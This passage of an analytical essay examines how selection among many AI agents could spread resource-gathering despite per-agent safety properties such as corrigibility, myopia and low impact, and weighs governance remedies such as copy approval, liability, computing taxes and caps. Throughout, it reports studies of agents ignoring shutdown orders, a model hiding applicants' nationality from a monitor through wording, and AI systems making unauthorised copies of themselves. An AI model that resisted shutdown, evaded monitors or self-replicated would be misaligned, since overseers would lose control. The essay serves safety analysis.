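| Corrigible | Work lost when the agent stops | Order it to acquire more | Each agent obeys its own owner, and nobody is in charge of them all |
| Myopic | Good plans that the overseer doesn't understand | Copy whichever versions did best over several years | Many agents repeat the same small habit every day |
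| Low-impact | Profitable actions that change too much | Reduce the penalty or run more copies | Many small gains make a large one |
| Limited optimisation | The very best results | Raise the standard or lower q | A rare grab becomes common across a million agents |

### What a safety cost does over time

A safety cost is the disadvantage in money, speed or ability that a system has because of a safety property. Thorstad illustrates it with a game in which an agent collects coins and can press a button to play for longer. If the short game has one coin and the long game has two, an ordinary agent presses the button every time and gets two coins. An agent trained to have no preference about timing presses it half the time and averages 1.5. If the long game had 100 coins, this second agent would still press the button half the time and would average 50.5.

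Cullen and colleagues found that their agents were 11 to 17 per cent more useful than ordinary ones in a similar game. But they measured usefulness by comparing each agent's result with the best possible result for the game length it had chosen, so an agent that chose the short game and missed 99 coins could still get the top score. They acknowledge this and plan to measure usefulness in the ordinary sense. For now, Thorstad's objection holds wherever an agent can gain by extending its own work. It matters less for a job like filing a tax return, where continuing gains nothing.

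MONA has a different drawback, which is that a system may perform worse when its overseer fails to recognise a good action. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that human experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because they think the risks are still too small to justify the possible loss of performance.

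Obedience can also be a disadvantage when an agent obeys the wrong people. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) hid orders to stop in files that agents read while working. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 and Anthropic's Fable 5 obeyed one. When the experimenters gave unsigned orders openly on the same set of tasks, Fable 5 failed to stop 23 per cent of the time and Gemini 4 per cent. Giving agents a way to check for the operator's signature reduced these failures to 0 and 1.1 per cent respectively. Good engineering can therefore reduce the disadvantage of corrigibility, since an agent that can check an order has less need to choose between obeying strangers and ignoring its owner.

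A safety property that slows growth even slightly can become rare if selection lasts long enough. Suppose unsafe agents, which lack the property, start as 1 in 100 and grow in number by 10 per cent a week, while safe agents grow by 9 per cent. The unsafe agents make up half the population after just under ten years. If the safe agents grow by 9.9 per cent, it takes about 97 years. Making the growth gap ten times smaller therefore gives people roughly ten times as long to act. A smaller gap also makes enforcement easier, because inspectors can offset it by removing fewer unsafe agents. In the first case, removing just 1 per cent of them each week would cut their growth to 8.9 per cent, below that of the safe agents.

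An agent at the other extreme wants to shut down and does so at the first opportunity. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes such an agent as fairly safe but not very useful. Selection would eliminate it almost immediately because nobody would copy it.

### Owners and copies

A corrigible agent is only as restrained as the person who gives it orders. An owner whose rivals are expanding may tell it to rent every processor the firm can afford. The agent would stop if asked, but the owner doesn't want it to stop. Soares's conditions protect the programmers' control, but don't protect the public from what the people in control decide to do.

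Limits on each agent's impact also don't rule out accumulation by the population. An owner who finds an agent too cautious can reduce λ, the weight on the impact penalty, or start ten more agents, each with its own allowance. Turner's method also compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The starting point includes whatever other agents have already acquired, so a newly installed agent has no reason to reverse it.

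Having no preference about shutdown times doesn't by itself stop an agent from making other agents, as one of the researchers behind *Towards shutdownable agents* conceded in a reply to a commenter. The researcher pointed out that exact copies would also have no such preference, and that producing a capable agent with different preferences would probably take a new round of training, which people could watch for. This is reassuring about what an agent would do on its own initiative, but it doesn't cover an owner who retrains the agent because a more persistent one earns more.

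Myopia is an especially weak safeguard against accumulation through selection. Suppose the bookkeeping agents in an industry are all entirely myopic, but a tenth of them habitually leave spare cash in the account at the end of the day. Each quarter, 5 per cent of the firms without spare cash fail, compared with 1 per cent of the firms with it, and new firms copy the agents of randomly chosen survivors. After ten years, 37 per cent of the agents have the habit, and the population has come to behave as if it were preparing for bad years, although no agent has looked beyond the end of the day.

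Farquhar and colleagues found something similar within a single training process. They asked a model to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality. In one version, the approval used as its reward depended on the loan decision that a second, fixed model made from the summary. The first model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, because this led to decisions that scored better. It was still optimising one step at a time, but its reward now carried information about later results. An owner who copies whichever agent made the most money last year also judges by results, and can restore the long-term pressure that myopic training removed.

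### A million small shares

Suppose a region's power stations supply 10 gigawatts, and a regulator considers an AI system low-impact if it uses no more than one two-millionth of the supply, or 5 kilowatts. A million systems that each use their full allowance would together use 5 gigawatts, half of the supply. Switching one of them off would free only 0.00005 per cent of the supply, so each owner could truthfully say that their system makes no noticeable difference.

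To keep the total to a tenth of the supply, the regulator would have to limit each system to 1 kilowatt, or to 500 watts if the number of systems doubled. The right limit for one system therefore depends on how many others there are, which its designer can't know in advance. Turner's penalty doesn't solve this, because it measures changes in one agent's own abilities, not the share of a common supply that all agents together use.

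Turner begins the thesis with a possible future in which thousands of narrow systems compete for people's attention and resources. The systems need not be very powerful, but they become difficult or impossible to uproot, until humanity has effectively lost control.

Separate low-impact systems can produce a large effect by design. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) describes two AI systems, Alice and Bob, that aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Alice supplies one coordinate and cares only about worlds in which Bob is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so her answer changes very little. Bob supplies the other coordinate and cares only about worlds in which Alice is switched off. Both are actually switched on, so the laser hits the asteroid and deflects it. The method fails if the two systems can move around and discover each other. The example shows that a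 guarantee about each system separately may not hold for the pair, although here people wanted the combined effect.

Limited optimisation has a similar weakness. If each of a million quantilisers makes a ruinous grab for resources at most once in 1,000 choices, there could be 1,000 grabs each time they all make a choice. If a successful grab provides the resources for more copies of that system, and the copies inherit whatever caused the grab, grabs will become more common.

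### Does filtering leave the hidden faults to spread?

Developers try to catch systems that lack these properties before releasing them. Removing the visible cases doesn't by itself make hidden ones spread, but this screening could still be self-defeating, because Ellen is partly right that inspection favours whatever it misses.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 versions of an agent, of which 9,000 are safe, 900 are visibly unsafe and 100 are unsafe in a way that tests miss. Filtering out the 900 reduces the unsafe share from 10 per cent to 1.1 per cent, but the hidden versions' share barely changes, since it was already 1 per cent. Whether the unsafe share then grows depends on whether being unsafe helps a version multiply. If unsafe versions grow by 10 per cent a round and safe ones by 5 per cent, the unsafe versions reach half the population after about 47 rounds without the filter and about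 97 with it. The filter delays that outcome by about 50 rounds but doesn't prevent it.

If hiding a fault cancels the advantage the fault gives, the hidden versions won't spread. They will also decline if the developer improves the tests enough to catch 1 in 20 of them each round. Ellen's conclusion therefore requires hidden faults that give a net advantage and remain hard to find.

Such faults needn't involve any attempt to hide. Biyani and colleagues tested agents on two sets of standard computing tasks, and explicit refusals or postponements made up only 17 per cent of the failures to stop on one set and 29 per cent on the other. In most of the other failures, the agent kept working. A developer who rejected only the versions that openly refused would therefore keep those that silently continued. Biyani and colleagues also built tests from real programmers' conversations, which outside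 judges found much harder to recognise as tests. This should make it harder for a model to behave well only when it is being tested.

Training a model against a detector is riskier than using the detector to reject finished versions, because training keeps adjusting the model until the detector no longer flags it. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves resistant bacteria alive. They add that training generally needs less data than evolution to find a way past the monitor.

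The monitor in their loan experiment failed to prevent concealment but probably didn't cause it, although at first it appears to have done. It penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries, and under ordinary training the model learned to conceal nationality in the wording. The model described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. But in one run the experimenters accidentally reversed the monitor's effect, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still concealed it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

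### When these properties do help

If every system has a safety property and every copy keeps it, selection has no variation to act on, however large an advantage a system without the property would have. This is easier to maintain if the property puts systems at little disadvantage, because owners then have little to gain by removing it.

The property currently varies between systems. Biyani and colleagues tested seven models on the same set of tasks with signature checks available, and the share of cases in which a model failed to stop ranged from 0 to 11.7 per cent. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, and anyone can download and alter its published weights. Even if every system had the property, part of the population could lose it if one developer trained a successor without it.

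Some evidence suggests that obedience to shutdown orders could become easy to achieve and common. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which three leading models kept working through a shutdown warning 88 to 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that expensive solutions may be unnecessary. The later *ShutdownMod* results support this conclusion for the best models, but some of the others confirmed that an order was genuine and still carried on, often to finish their work.

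Even if every system is low-impact, their small shares of resources can add up. A million identical low-impact systems could together use half of the power supply. Corrigibility is more useful here because it lets people reverse the accumulation after they notice it. Corrigible systems will accept a lower limit and won't hide their machines or bargain to keep them.

People would still have to set that limit. Somebody would need to measure the total and have the authority to make many owners cut back together, since an owner who cut back alone would lose business to competitors. Hospitals and payment systems would also need some way to operate with less AI, or nobody would dare to order the cut.

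An order to stop could itself select for agents that fail to obey it. In the tests built from real programmers' conversations, agents failed to stop 1.4 per cent of the time. At that rate, an order to a million agents would leave 14,000 running. Their operators could still end the processes or cut the power if they controlled the machines. But if people later rebuilt the population by copying the agents that had kept working, the new population would be less corrigible than the old one.

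## Which safeguards act on selection, and which only on individual reasoning?

Corrigibility, myopia and low impact are designed for a single agent. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), observes that most other safety methods are too, including training from human feedback. Lewontin's conditions suggest measures that act on a population. Selection for resource-gathering stops if systems can't pass on the habit, if they all behave alike, or if gathering resources no longer helps them multiply. People can also limit the available resources, which restricts what the population holds even if selection continues.

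### Who may make a copy

Traits can be inherited only if systems are copied, so Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want people to keep control of copying. According to The Brighter Side of News, their PNAS paper proposes requiring human approval before an agent deploys itself or starts running on its own machine, and checking where adapters and merged models (made by combining other models' weights) came from. Approval limits the number of copies, while the checks limit what those copies inherit. Cloud companies are well placed to enforce approval because they could refuse to rent a machine unless a named person had approved its use.

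The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that the researchers want this control to be "absolute and complete", since any gap favours whatever can get through it. Suppose a million agents multiply only with approval, and their number is steady. If one agent finds a way to copy itself without approval and its line doubles every week, its descendants will outnumber all the others after 20 weeks. Inspectors could make the line shrink by deleting more than half of the escaped copies each week, unless harder-to-find variants kept appearing.

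Boudry also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The ban would apply to developers and users, but would do little against an agent that had already escaped. Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in the computers they ran on. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can also copy them without permission. In September 2026, two members of the US Congress, one from each party, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. The bill seeks national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents in government and corporate networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). Such standards would help find escaped copies, at least on networks whose owners cooperate.

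### The evolvability assessment

Rana and Singh argue that regulators can't control copying, inheritance or selection until they have a reproducible way to decide which systems need it. They propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing checks, which mostly cover a system's intended use, abilities, security and human oversight. Assessors would look for the five properties described earlier.

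A bookkeeping agent might edit its own instructions, keep them from month to month, compete with other firms' agents and have a login for a cloud service. It would then have four of the five, lacking only the ability to start copies. Rana and Singh would make its release depend on rules that stop it from gaining that ability, including that it may not rent cloud computers without a person involved or deploy itself unsupervised. Each version would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke. The developer would also have to run the agent in a restricted environment, have its riskier actions logged independently, and test whether it still accepts shutdown in unfamiliar conditions.

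These rules would make it much harder for agents to run their own evolution, but would do less about evolution run by owners. If a thousand firms copied the most profitable bookkeeping agent every quarter, each copy could satisfy every rule while average computing use rose. Rana and Singh count market performance as a selection pressure, so an assessor might notice the problem, but their release rules don't limit it. They also don't specify how many of the five properties, or how much of each, should trigger controls.

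Lineage records may be their most useful proposal for this problem. Developers would log the history of each agent's prompts, memories, tools, adapters and settings. If the records also covered resource use, researchers could use them to tell whether resource acquisition came from selection or from planning.

### Making systems alike

If every agent has the same spending limit, selection can't favour agents that lack one. Regulators, industry bodies and cloud companies could set a common limit like this, but current American laws mostly don't. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful models that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Reports help regulators learn how developers differ, but they don't remove the differences.

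In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) explains why removing variation is hard. He was writing about a future in which people could copy their minds onto computers, and he feared that those who kept their hobbies and pleasures would lose out to those who spent everything on growth. Error-checking could make the copies practically exact, but minds would still change as they learned, gained new abilities and combined parts from one another. Preventing that might require a completely static society. Some people would also want to copy themselves as often as possible from the start. He concluded that blocking new variants could only supplement other measures.

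This is less discouraging for a narrow standard, such as a rule that no agent may spend more than $500 a day without approval, because it leaves agents free to learn almost anything else. But the rule has to apply to every agent, and compliance has to be checked in normal operation. Volkswagen cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the tests and cut emissions only during them.

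### Changing which systems pay

Bostrom thought changing what succeeds was more promising. Liability law can already do this. If a firm has to pay for the harm its agent causes, harmful agents become less profitable and fewer people copy them. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm on its own.

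Liability is much weaker against a company that can move its assets out of reach. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, describes a paper in which Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre imagine thousands of companies run by software and registered in the Marshall Islands. When regulators pursue one, it moves its assets to sister companies, and the group founds new ones. Suppose breaking a rule earns such a company $1 million, with a 1 in 10 chance of a $20 million fine. The expected fine of $2 million should deter it. But if it has moved all but $100,000 out of reach, its expected loss is only $10,000. The people running a rival company would also risk prison. Strict liability could then make selection worse, because honest firms would bear a cost that evasive ones escaped.

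Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable person with real control and responsibility. They also want a national registry that gives each AI agent an identifier, like a car's number plate, linked to a human supervisor. They admit they haven't worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the responsible human. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would create a federal registry of trusted agents and require agents to act like fiduciaries, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026). A fiduciary has to put a client's interests first. That protects the client, but an agent that buys up processors for its client can still leave less for everyone else.

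Registration makes liability, taxes and limits easier to apply, because it lets officials find out who is responsible for an agent and how many agents one person runs. It doesn't slow any type of agent by itself.

A tax is more suitable where the harm is spread too thinly for anyone to sue. In an earlier example, agents using r units of computing power grew in number by 6√r − r per cent a period, so selection pushed the population towards 9 units each. A tax that doubled the cost of computing would change the growth rate to 6√r − 2r per cent, which is highest at 2.25 units. No agent would need to understand the tax, since owners would find agents that used less computing power more profitable and copy them. Bostrom proposed taxing efficient but worthless ways of life and subsidising valuable ones. He preferred this to a ban because people could continue the taxed activity where it was most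 productive.

Many governments already tax electricity, so they have some of the systems needed to collect such a tax. But owners could move their agents to a country without one, and the tax would have to rise whenever computing became cheaper. A government that came to depend on the revenue might also hesitate to reduce the activity it taxed.

Licensing can close a market to systems that fail a test. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), a US executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for assessing advanced models and ruled out compulsory licensing before release. In the same month, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. Mills reports that this was the first time the country had applied export controls directly to model weights.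 Export licences limit where a model can spread, but not how many copies run in the United States.

Large buyers can change which agents grow fastest without banning any. Suppose agents with a strict spending limit grow by 4 per cent a period and other agents by 5 per cent. If governments reserve some contracts for the limited agents, and this adds 2 percentage points to their growth, they will eventually become the majority. They would lose this advantage if private demand grew so much that the contracts added less than 1 point.

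Buyers could also change how they compare agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that selecting agents by their performance relative to others can favour aggression. Suppose one agent raises its owner's profit by $2 million, while another adds nothing but costs a rival $3 million. An owner who judges by the lead over rivals would prefer the second agent, while one who judges by profit would prefer the first. The paper also recommends research on training environments that reward cooperation, but the same environment won't affect every model equally. In Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, populations of Claude agents kept cooperating at a rate of 80 to 90 per cent over the generations. Cooperation among GPT-4 agents started at around 70 per cent and fell, and among Gemini agents it was often below 60 per cent.

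### Limiting computing power

A cap on computing power works even if nobody knows which agents are acquisitive. Governments could limit the size or electricity supply of data centres, which are much easier to find than agents. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022, but this affects which countries get the chips more than how many chips AI systems use worldwide.

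In the earlier example of translation agents competing for 1,020 units, the total never rose, but the average agent's share nearly tripled as heavy users replaced light ones. A cap can therefore hold down the total without stopping selection. Influence can also grow under a cap on computing power. If software improves so that each agent needs half as much computing, the same data centres can run twice as many agents, and those agents may earn more money and control more of the economy.

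The cap's effect also depends on whom it applies to. If each company may use 1,000 processors, an owner with 50 companies may use 50,000. A limit on each responsible person would avoid this, if a registry could reliably identify that person.

### A closed market for agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose combining several kinds of safeguard. They worry that highly general abilities may first appear in a group of agents, none of which has them alone. For example, a group might produce a financial report by having one agent assign the work, another find company filings, another extract the figures and another analyse them. Testing each agent separately could miss what the group can do.

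They therefore want agents to trade in a controlled market separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved channels, and people would check payments, code and messages before these affected the outside world. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, classifies such markets by how easily things pass in and out and by whether people designed them or they arose spontaneously. In a well-sealed market, an agent could become rich in the market's own currency without gaining power over people.

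A sealed market would also be less useful, and human checks would slow it down, so its owners would have the same reason to open it that the furniture maker had to remove the approval step. It would therefore be hard to keep a profitable industry inside a sealed market, though such a market would be a good place for experiments.

The proposal has four layers of protection: the market's rules, safety training and testing for individual agents, monitoring, and regulation. If each layer independently missed 1 danger in 10, all four would miss only 1 in 10,000. If they shared the same blind spot, all four might miss 1 in 10. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the layers' weaknesses need to be largely unrelated, which would be hard to achieve if the trading agents and the monitoring systems all ran on the same model.

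### How the measures compare

The table gives rough judgements, which assume that people seriously try to enforce each measure.

| Measure | Effect on one agent that plans for resources | Effect on selection for resource-gathering |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigible, myopic or low-impact design | Weakens | Weakens, but only if nearly every system has it |
| Human approval of copies | Weakens | Weakens, but makes worse if escaped copies go unnoticed |
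| Evolvability assessment | Weakens, through shutdown tests | Weakens where agents copy themselves; no effect where owners copy them |
| Common spending limit | Weakens | Stops selection for higher spending if nobody is exempt |
| Liability | Weakens, by making owners careful | Weakens where victims can sue; makes worse if evasive firms escape it |
| Tax on computing power | Weakens | Weakens |
| Licensing and procurement rules | Weakens where tests find the fault | Weakens in the markets they cover |
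| Cap on computing power | Weakens | Stops growth in total computing use; no effect on the shift towards heavier users |
| Registration alone | No effect | No effect |
| One uniform model | Makes worse if its goals are bad | Stops selection between models; no effect between prompts or firms |
| One dominant system | Makes worse | Stops, while it keeps control |

A planner can study a rule and look for a way around it, so rules that work well against selection may work less well against planning. Suppose inspectors count processors on the last day of each month. An agent that habitually rents extra machines on that day will be caught every time. A planner will return the machines the day before and rent them again afterwards. Selection could produce the same trick, but it would usually take longer.

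### Does it take a single power?

Bostrom argued that local measures can't control selection for long. Suppose two countries have economies of equal size, and one taxes computing so heavily that its economy grows by 2 per cent a year instead of 3. After about 71 years, the other country's economy will be twice as large, and selection would then be acting between countries. The cautious country might foresee this and drop its tax well before it fell behind. Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could steer evolution permanently, because it would have no outside rivals.

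His conclusion is less extreme than it sounds, because the definition of a singleton is so broad. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or even a shared moral code that reliably enforced itself. This makes the claim almost circular, since nearly any lasting way to control competition would count as a singleton.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Farming may have spread this way. It fed more people from the same land, so farmers displaced hunter-gatherers, even though early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease. Three things could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or a defensive advantage so great that a society could safely ignore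 its competitors.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. With values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the minimum is about 34 per cent. Assadi concludes that anyone who dismisses the possibility must be very confident that at least one safeguard will exist. That is true, but moderate confidence in each of them can be enough. If each safeguard has a two-in-three chance when the earlier ones fail, the minimum is below 4 per cent.

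Groups can sometimes coordinate without a central authority. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They policed the system themselves, which was fairly easy because each fisher could see who was in the wrong place. Countries could similarly monitor each other's data centres, though it is harder to see what the computers are doing. They could also deposit money that they would forfeit if they broke an agreement, as some researchers have proposed for climate treaties.

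Inspection software can itself be rigged. Assadi describes a 2015 contest to write code that looked honest but would cheat in a nuclear disarmament inspection. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a real warhead, which would let a country get credit for destroying weapons it had kept.

A defensive advantage would let a careful country accept slower growth. The Andaman Islanders kept their way of life partly because the sea stopped farming peoples from reaching them for a long time. It is hard to see what would give a country similar protection when software can cross borders in seconds.

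The case against a world government is that it could become a permanent tyranny. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who points out that people under a global totalitarian state would have no freer country to compare it with. The state could also stagnate without falling behind anyone. Bostrom acknowledged the same danger, and in *What is a singleton?* (2006) he wrote that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. Assadi suggests that promoting coordination may be better than promoting a world government. That seems right for computing power, since the United States and China have most of the advanced AI chips and could agree to limit much of the world's supply without either governing the other.

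### One model, or one system

Requiring everyone to use a single approved model would remove the differences between models, but any flaw in that model would affect every agent. Suppose each of 100 models has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing seriously this year, and each runs 1 per cent of the world's agents. There is a 63 per cent chance that at least one model will fail, but a failure will probably affect few agents, and their owners can switch to another model. If all the agents run on one model, there is a 1 per cent chance that they all fail at once. The expected number of faulty agents is the same in both cases, but hospitals and power companies would much rather face occasional small failures than risk a total one.

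Flaws can also spread between similar agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment by Gu and colleagues in which one malicious image could spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents. Its suggested remedies include using a variety of models, introducing updates gradually and watching for agents that behave too much alike.

But diversity is riskier when a fault helps an agent multiply. If one of the 100 models rents processors without permission and earns more as a result, selection could spread that fault from 1 per cent of agents to most of them. A sensible compromise is to standardise the few traits that matter most for accumulation, such as spending limits and the inability to start copies, and to keep variety in training data, design and suppliers. Several independently written programs should enforce the shared limits, so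 that one bug doesn't disable them all.

A dominant AI system could end competition more thoroughly by preventing rivals from arising. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is most predictive for this kind of agent. The system could protect people from selection for as long as its goals stayed good, but if its goals were bad, people would have no comparable system to help them resist it. A tax or a treaty can also fail, but governments can usually change it after they discover the mistake.
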